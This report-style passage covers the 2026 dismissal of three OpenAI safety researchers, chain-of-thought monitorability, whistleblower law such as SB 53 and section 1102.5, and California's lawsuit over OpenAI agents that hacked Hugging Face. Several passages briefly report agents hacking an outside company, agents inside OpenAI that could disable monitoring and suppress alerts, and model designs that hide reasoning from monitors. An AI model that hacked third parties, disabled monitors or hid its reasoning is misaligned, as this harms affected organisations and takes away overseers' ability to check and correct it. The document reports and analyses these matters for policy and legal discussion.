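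OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one of the story's sources. The size of the move suggests that the staff's complaints were justified. But OpenAI agents under test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and management may have acted more because of that than because of years of complaints.

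In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its most advanced model, but the public did not learn of the intrusion until 2024. OpenAI said the hacker reached only messaging channels open to the whole company. Reuters reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to board members after this intrusion. In his interview, he does not name the incident that prompted the memo, and a footnote to the transcript withdraws an earlier link to a different event.

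In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced a criminal charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025 (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend those meetings. Security staff later found a similar device in his bag, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

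According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, Alfozan was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and he is charged with attempting to intercept conversations, not with stealing trade secrets. The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

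These incidents give a security chief strong reason to let fewer employees open sensitive files and to monitor more closely what they do with them. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify Alfozan. Similar monitoring could catch another spy, but it could also reveal which employee had contacted a reporter or an outside expert. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

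The same incidents also strengthen the case for freer reporting. For years, almost no one outside OpenAI knew how weak its defences might be, and competition gave managers a reason to put off expensive repairs. Some employees wanted more secrecy and needed someone with power over management to listen. Publishing the full details in a newspaper would have helped intruders, but the board or a government agency could have acted on them in private.

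A company can restrict access to its code and weights without restricting who may hear a warning. Deciding who may read test reports and security reviews is harder, because each additional reader might leak them but might also notice that something is wrong. If OpenAI limits those documents to a small group, it should give somebody outside that group, such as a board committee with its own technical staff, the right to read them.

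## OpenAI in 2026: three safety researchers dismissed over contacts with outside evaluators

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, had chosen which outsiders to consult. No court has ruled on the dismissals, and on several points only one side has given a public account.

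### The summer debate over hidden reasoning

Since late 2024, OpenAI and its rivals have offered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. By reading these steps, a company can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat or break a rule. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability, known as monitorability. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

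A developer could also design a model to reason for longer but write down less of its reasoning. Such a model might be more capable, but people could check less of that reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that workers at several AI companies discussed these designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

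By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he gave Greenblatt. The proposal could have been made without those secrets, because the general case against hidden reasoning is public. But whether OpenAI was building such a model, and how, would have been among its most valuable secrets, and someone could easily hint at the answer in a long conversation about the proposal.

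### METR's inquiry and Greenblatt's two roles

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company's researchers read the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. OpenAI also agreed to let METR investigate.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief" in the report they published in late August.

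METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the agents' logs, so he had a legitimate reason to discuss the Hugging Face incident with Korbak. He was also campaigning against the model designs that OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. Korbak says they communicated on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

### The leak investigation

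On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

The company's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found on the phones that some of the researchers had set those chats to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

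Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material, and he told the Journal that he never gives such material to reporters. METR has since hired him. Financial Express reports that the three researchers also deny being the newspaper's source. OpenAI has not published evidence that any of them was, and other people who knew about Astra's design could have talked to a reporter.

California law probably allowed the company to ask for the phones. Section 980 of the state's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking to see workers' personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The employer may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A search for messages with one suspected leaker fits the exception much better than a search of the whole phone.

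### The reason each researcher was given

**Korbak** says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He later told the Journal that the company had accused him of a breach of trust for dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". These accounts are compatible if the company was objecting to his Signal messages with Greenblatt, who was working for METR. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

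Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited their use of disappearing messages. A company spokeswoman confirmed to the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

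**Wang's** case appears to have little to do with METR. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove that access almost a year earlier, but IT never did, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. By her account, she told the executive immediately, shared the contents with nobody and asked IT again to remove her access.

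The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with "the access itself". She may have meant that Wang was entitled to use the inbox but did something wrong with what she found there. If so, the company has not said what that was.

OpenAI has described the misconduct differently over time. When the Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, people familiar with the matter said the company had told employees that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A spokesperson quoted by Common Dreams said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI later told NPR, according to KJZZ's report, that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The broader wording fits Wang's case better, but it makes the accusation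 harder to answer because readers cannot tell which policy any of them broke.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety committees. They wrote that they had not mishandled sensitive information and that Korbak had believed he was following company policy when he worked to build trust with the evaluators. They also wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They acknowledged that the company was writing some of its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, because it had never dealt with such an incident. If the rules were changing that quickly, the researchers could have broken one in good faith.

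The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models and let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a "pretext" for ending its work with auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. The evidence for this chilling effect comes from the dismissed researchers themselves, but at least some people at OpenAI probably became more cautious after watching security staff inspect colleagues' phones.

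OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement printed by The Indian Express. It said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said it never dismisses employees for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It agreed with the researchers about monitorability and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It would not discuss the violations further because it generally keeps employment matters private.

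Companies have good reasons for that practice. If OpenAI had published the messages, it might have exposed the secret it was trying to protect, or accused the researchers of misconduct in a way they could not easily answer. But if the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI also gave them no written reasons, and privacy does not explain that. A private letter naming the policy and the date of each violation would have revealed nothing to the public.

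### Whether the law protected contacts with METR

After the first reports, Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and said he would send the company a demand for transparency. Whether the three researchers legally count as whistleblowers depends largely on what they reported and to whom.

METR was not an authorised recipient under any of the main statutes. The federal trade secret immunity, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and SB 53, the state's law for frontier developers, all omit outside evaluators. Even if the federal immunity had covered disclosures to METR, it would not have protected the researchers from dismissal.

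Korbak's better argument is that OpenAI gave him permission. A worker who discloses a secret with its owner's consent has not misappropriated it, and OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR. The scope of that permission is harder to determine. It probably covered explaining the agents' logs to Greenblatt, but it would not have covered describing Astra's architecture to him. Korbak denies sharing anything of that kind.

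Balesni says he had a different permission, which let him discuss a proposal about model designs with Greenblatt. He could therefore talk about architecture in general, but presumably not about OpenAI's own. OpenAI could reasonably expect a senior researcher to understand that limit without a written list, but expecting him to know how many conversations amounted to "speaking too much" would be less reasonable.

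Using Signal does not in itself reveal a trade secret, so the choice of app alone would not give OpenAI a trade secret claim. It could still breach company policy and be a reason to dismiss someone. OpenAI also had a practical reason to keep these messages. California's attorney general had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August, and a company under investigation needs records of what its staff told outsiders about the incident. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI had told Korbak which app to use when it gave him the job, but none of the published accounts includes such an instruction.

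The researchers' conversations inside OpenAI had more legal protection than their conversations with METR. Balesni raised his concerns with a senior executive, and Korbak complained to colleagues about METR's access. Section 1102.5 can cover internal reports like these, but only if they concern a suspected violation of law. It is probably legal to choose a model design that hides the model's reasoning or to give an evaluator limited access.

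SB 53 may help Balesni more because it also protects some reports of catastrophic danger that do not involve a violation. He would have to link a possible change in model design to a danger specific enough to meet the statute. A court might consider a warning about a future design premature, although the warning would be of little use after the company had built the model.

Wang had also signed a public letter in July that called for an international effort to slow AI development. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to KJZZ. A public letter is not a report to an authorised recipient, so section 1102.5 would not protect her for signing it. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code restrict employers' control over workers' political activities, and she could argue that they cover a campaign for an international agreement. She would still have to show that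 OpenAI dismissed her because of the campaign, and the company evidently did not dismiss everyone who signed.

### What each side would have to prove

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. In a suit under section 1102.5, a researcher would first have to identify a protected report and show that it contributed to the dismissal. The timing gives some support to such a claim, since Balesni and Korbak were pressing the company about monitorability and METR's access only weeks earlier. But The Information's article also appeared in those weeks, so the timing is equally consistent with a genuine leak investigation.

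If a researcher got that far, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It would not necessarily have to prove that anyone leaked, because California employers can generally dismiss staff at will, even for a mistaken reason, as long as the law does not forbid that reason. OpenAI could try to show that investigators honestly concluded the researchers had broken its rules, and that it had dismissed other people for similar conduct.

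Evidence about how OpenAI treated other employees could decide the case. The company's explanation for dismissing Korbak and Balesni would look weak if many others used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, but much stronger if it had enforced a written ban on disappearing messages before. For Wang, a court would want to see her requests to the IT department, her message to the executive and the record of which emails she opened. All of these should exist, so her dispute may be the easiest to check.

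Because the messages were deleted, Korbak and Balesni cannot use them to show that the conversations were harmless, and OpenAI cannot quote a secret from them. Greenblatt's copies would not help if the app deleted them too. People who work on AI security have ordinary reasons for not leaving sensitive conversations on a phone, though a suspicious investigator might infer from the deletion that they had something to hide.

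To win a trade secret or confidentiality claim against the researchers, OpenAI would have to identify what they disclosed and prove that they disclosed it. A loss of trust would not be enough. An employer can dismiss a worker on evidence that would not support a lawsuit, so the dismissals do not establish that the three leaked anything.

A pending case against xAI may produce a clearer ruling on internal reports. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued the company in a California state court. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about the safety of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leadership. These allegations are also unproven. Because Kim says he complained to his supervisors, the court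 would not have to decide whether an outside evaluator counts as a protected recipient.

### The access rules of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements with METR that October. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Anthropic said those had a high risk of leaking.

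For an Anthropic employee, this is much better than having to guess. Suppose the employee with the report on a model's help with weapons worked there. She could presumably show METR the report without first proving that Anthropic had broken a law, because the company has told staff to share information and the exclusion for architectures does not cover a test result. She would need to check that the report did not fall into another excluded category. If it did not, she would have the company's permission to talk to an evaluator, which neither section 1102.5 nor the federal immunity provides.

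But the exclusion covers the subject that OpenAI's researchers were arguing about. METR might notice that a new model writes down much less of its reasoning, ask an engineer why, and get no answer. It could still test the consequences, for example by giving the model opportunities to misbehave and counting how often someone reading the chain of thought caught the misbehavior. METR would then learn whether monitoring worked on those tests, but not whether the next version of the design was likely to make monitoring less effective.

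It may also be hard to tell which details count as architecture, since engineers could disagree about whether the length of a model's hidden reasoning is a test result or part of its design. Anthropic has a fair reason to be strict, because evaluators work with several rival developers and could reveal a design by asking a careless question. A better compromise might be to let one or two METR researchers inspect the design on Anthropic's premises, under an agreement not to carry the details elsewhere. OpenAI's experience with Greenblatt suggests that the agreement should also say what those researchers may work on afterwards.

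OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Redacting a report harms an evaluation less than withholding evidence from the evaluator, because an evaluator who has seen the redacted material can take it into account and may be able to tell readers whether it changes the conclusions. Outsiders still have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and a company could redact a finding just because it was embarrassing. An independent reviewer who had seen both versions could check for that.

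The published descriptions of both arrangements do not explain whether an employee may message an evaluator outside the company's own systems, whether permission to talk to METR extends to its contractors, or what the penalty is for an honest mistake. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. A short document could list the people, subjects and apps that are approved, and name someone who would answer employees' questions in writing. This would also help the company, which could cite the exact rule when it disciplined someone.

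No access agreement makes an evaluator an authorised recipient. An employee who gives METR something from an excluded category is acting without the company's consent, and the statutes protect her no more than they would without the agreement. A company can also narrow or end the agreement whenever its contract with the evaluator allows, possibly just when the evaluator has begun to find problems.

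### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

At about the time of the dismissals, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes it as part of the state's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish workers it believes may talk to the government, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI feared the researchers would go to Bonta. Its security team had inspected the phones a week before the dismissals, which also counts against a link between the subpoena and the dismissals.

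Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office blamed the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of thwarting the state's investigation. The state said OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. The opening paragraphs quote a warning by current and former employees that rapid progress could lead to an "irreversible loss of control", but they do not mention the three dismissals or accuse OpenAI of punishing staff who raise concerns.

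California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. It wants court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct. A win for the state would not give the researchers their jobs back. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on either claim.

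OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

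Part of the complaint supports the researchers' worry about monitoring. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The disclosure and the research make Korbak and Balesni's warnings look well founded, but they are not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

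The lawsuit could make it easier for other employees to report. Bonta's office invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state has set out its theory that unsafe testing and misleading statements are illegal, so an employee who knows of an undisclosed incident no longer has to work out alone which law it might violate. If she reports the suspected violation to the office in confidence, the federal immunity and section 1102.5 should both cover her, though section 1102.5 has a trade secret exception. Because a case is already open, she could also describe the incident and let the state demand the records, avoiding the risks of copying them.

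## California's SB 53 and the secrecy of reports once officials hold them

Once an employee reports a danger to California's attorney general, officials may pass the report on, lose it to a hacker or have to produce it in court. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, determines who can safely make such a report and exempts it from public records requests. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

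### From the employee to the attorney general

Suppose the employee with the test report on help with weapons works for one of these companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), finds the definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. LawAI also found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. Companies often keep their computing totals secret, so an employee elsewhere may not know whether the Act applies to her employer.

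A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving information to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts as contributing, unless substantially similar information is already public.

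The Act's wording protects a covered employee who reports a foreseeable catastrophe before anyone is hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press was too pessimistic in classing it as offering no protection before harm occurs. LawAI's criticism of the high threshold is fairer, because a tester cannot easily calculate whether a risk would kill 49 people or 51.

The list of protected recipients omits outside evaluators, journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports from developers. An employee who suspects a violation can still report it to the office under section 1102.5. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" on the list covers members of Congress.

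A covered employee who reports trade secrets has more protection under SB 53 than under section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain no trade secret exception, and they forbid a developer to enforce a contract that prevents her from making a protected report. The company therefore could not dismiss her for giving the attorney general the test report, or enforce her confidentiality agreement against her for doing so. It might still sue her for misappropriation, because SB 53 grants no immunity from trade secret law. She could argue that the suit was retaliation, but the Act does not settle whether it would be.

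The federal immunity would help her if she suspected a violation of law, and SB 53 makes such a violation easier to identify. It prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If the company has misled the public about the model's safeguards, she can report a suspected breach of SB 53. A colleague who is not a covered employee could report the same breach under section 1102.5, but would have to contend with that section's trade secret exception.

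### What a developer may redact

The public may already have seen a version of the test results, because a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

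The company could therefore remove the working prompts to protect the public and the testing method to protect a trade secret. It would struggle to show that it also had to remove the finding that the model helps people build weapons. But SB 53 does not require anyone to check redactions before publication, nor does it require developers to send the state an unredacted copy.

An employee may be the only person who both knows what a redaction hides and has a reason to object. If she thinks the company used a trade secret claim to hide a bad result, she can report that as a violation. The attorney general could then demand the original, which is why the five-year rule matters. A large developer that publishes a noncompliant document may owe up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

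### Three exemptions from public records requests

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents that state and local agencies hold. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from it:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services;
- reports of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models;
- reports from covered employees under the Act's whistleblower provisions.

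California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access. The legislature found that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", but did not mention trade secrets in that finding. An earlier draft of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), also required yearly outside audits from 2030 and exempted the auditors' summaries from public access. Legislators later removed the audit requirement.

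The attorney general can therefore refuse a newspaper's request for the employee's report. A report from a colleague who is not a covered employee falls outside the third exemption, but the state can withhold it under Section 7923.600 of the Government Code. That section predates SB 53 and exempts complaints to the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services.

An exemption lets the state refuse a request but does not require officials to keep the document secret. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know and to protect them from unauthorised access. It imposes no similar duty for employee reports. LawAI notes that reporting channels outside the company are not required to be anonymous or confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a secure portal for confidential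 submissions, but the portal is for critical safety incidents and developers' risk summaries, which do not include test reports on unreleased models.

The attorney general may send an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the risk of revealing the employee's identity. This looks like an oversight, because the Act forbids compromising employees' confidentiality in the annual summary of their reports that the attorney general must produce from January 2027.

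### When a federal agency holds the report

If the attorney general sends a copy of a report to a federal agency, that copy comes under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public records law, and SB 53's exemption does not apply to it. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only records that another federal statute keeps secret, and Congress has not passed such a statute for reports by employees of AI companies.

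Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received from food stamps. Lower courts had generally required agencies to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would have required genuine harm to the owner's interests.

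After *Argus Leader*, an agency has less need to ask whether a rival could use the test report, so it can more easily withhold an embarrassing finding with little competitive value. A 2016 amendment to FOIA requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but judges have disagreed about what this requirement adds under Exemption 4.

Exemption 7(D) protects the employee more than the company. An agency can withhold law enforcement records that could reasonably be expected to identify a confidential source, and in a criminal investigation it can also withhold what the source supplied. In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to presume that everyone who talks to the FBI does so in confidence, so the employee should ask for a written promise of confidentiality before she shares anything. She would have less protection if the agency collected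 her report only to help write policy, because the exemption covers records compiled for law enforcement.

These exemptions also allow officials to withhold information but do not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority. Violators can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be removed from office. The Act would not apply to the California attorney general's staff, who are state employees.

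A company cannot enforce section 1905 directly, but it can try to stop a release through what lawyers call a reverse FOIA suit. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler wanted to keep the government from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor section 1905 gave Chrysler a right to sue, but that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, let it ask a court to review the decision.

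A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify the submitter before they release confidential commercial information, so that companies have time to object. This procedure works poorly for a whistleblower's report because the employee is the submitter. The agency would notify her, and the company might not learn of the request for the report until after its release. If the agency asked the company whether the report contained trade secrets, the company would learn that someone had given the agency a report.

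### How confidential reports get out

Records laws govern how officials respond to requests, but they don't protect reports from hackers. Federal courts have already suffered serious attacks on the electronic system that stores sealed filings. After the judiciary's administrative office announced an apparent breach in January 2021, courts began accepting highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and storing them on stand-alone computers. In August 2025 the office disclosed new attacks. Politico reported fears that the hackers had exposed the identities of confidential informants, and *The New York Times* reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible.

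A worker who files a test report under seal keeps her federal immunity even if a foreign government steals the report, but the company may still lose its trade secret. She would do better to ask the court about its procedure for filing on paper before she files the working prompts.

Officials can also expose people by accident. The California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, now receives SB 53's employee reports. In June 2022 the department launched an online dashboard of firearms data that exposed the names, addresses and other details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. A law firm the department hired to investigate found that the exposure was unintentional and blamed inadequate training, expertise and oversight.

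An agency can reveal a source without publishing anything. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that a Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, questioning an executive about the trading firm Pipeline, had shown him a whistleblower's notebook, and the executive recognised the handwriting. An AI company might need less than that to identify a source. If investigators showed its managers a test report, its logs might reveal that only four people had opened that version. To avoid exposing a source this way, investigators may have to obtain a fresh copy of a document from the company before questioning managers about it.

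Reports could also be exposed through court discovery. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company could ask the state who had complained and what they had supplied. The public records exemption would not block that demand because it covers only requests from the public. The state could invoke the California Evidence Code's privileges for official information and informers' identities, but a judge may have to weigh them against the need for disclosure. The informer privilege protects people who report violations of law, so an employee who reported only a danger might not qualify. A judge who ordered disclosure could still restrict the document to the lawyers and their experts.

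Legislators can release reports they receive and change the law to obtain others. Freedom Bunker's *Senate Sends Epstein Files Act II To Trump Unanimously* (2026) describes a bill that the Senate passed on 2 December 2026. The bill would give any member of Congress access within seven days to the Justice Department's unredacted files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It would also stop the US attorney general from withholding the files under law enforcement privilege, attorney-client privilege and several other grounds. The White House had not said whether President Trump would sign it. After an AI disaster, Congress could pass a similar law for safety reports, including ones that employees had made years earlier believing they would stay confidential.

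### Secure intake and expert staff

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch propose anonymous and secure reporting channels, strong confidentiality policies and response deadlines. They also want officials who can understand and check a report that a model helps with bioweapons, then decide what to do. The attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

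Employees have little faith that this expertise exists yet. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. Staff who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues, but the unanimity is still striking. Ganz and Koch warn that American employees might take their concerns to the EU AI Office instead, because it already has a whistleblowing channel.

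The expertise is scarce partly because companies and governments compete for the same people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. Of Ziosi's twelve co-authors, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. An official who reads one developer's secrets could similarly go to work for its competitor. The state would need to record who opened each report and hold former staff to their duty of confidence.

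LawAI wants the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to work closely together. Staff in a designated office serving both could take the employee's account first and ask for documents only when needed. They could store her name separately from the test report and keep working prompts on a machine with no network connection. An expert could then check the finding without learning who supplied it. The burden of these measures would be small compared with the damage from a leak, but the office would also need power to act. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law.

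### Objections from the public and from companies

One objection to SB 53's exemptions is that people cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The state could hold a credible report that a widely used model helps people build weapons, and the public might see only an anonymised entry in an annual summary. Reporters could not use a public records request to find out whether officials had ignored the warning.

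The San Francisco Public Press encountered this problem when it investigated SB 53. In early September 2025, late amendments narrowed the bill's whistleblower provisions, which had originally covered contractors, board members and all employees. The newspaper asked for legislative records that might show who had influenced the changes. The Senate Rules Committee supplied letters to other committees but no direct communications with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, or his staff, citing an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, called the amended bill "nowhere near good enough" if California passed no other AI safety law.

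SB 53 can also leave the state uninformed. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. Most of the Act's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed in August 2026 requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. More monitoring would probably produce more incident reports, but the public could not request them under the present exemptions.

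Companies, by contrast, worry that their secrets will leak. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He thought that if too many people had whistleblower protection, more of them would use it unfairly. Companies may also doubt that a state office can protect secrets that foreign intelligence services want, which is reasonable given the breaches of the courts' filing system.

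Restricting who may report does little to solve the storage problem, however. One covered employee could send the attorney general the company's most sensitive document, while a hundred contractors could describe dangers without revealing any method. Protecting the company's secrets depends more on what officials collect and how they store it. Some commentators who usually favour innovation over regulation seem comfortable with protected reporting. According to LawAI, the investor Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball reacted favourably to bills such as SB 53.

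The legislature could address much of the public's objection without exposing methods or sources. It could require the attorney general to publish the substance of a serious warning after checking it, leaving out the prompts and the employee's name. It could also add an expiry date to the exemption, which SB 53 lacks, since publishing a report on a safeguard the developer replaced years ago may no longer endanger anyone.

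### Secrets in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), Senator Grassley's pending bill, contains no clause on trade secrets or classified information. It would forbid retaliation for "any lawful act" in reporting an AI violation or a security vulnerability to an enforcement agency, to Congress or to a responsible person inside the company. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The employee could win reinstatement and double back pay.

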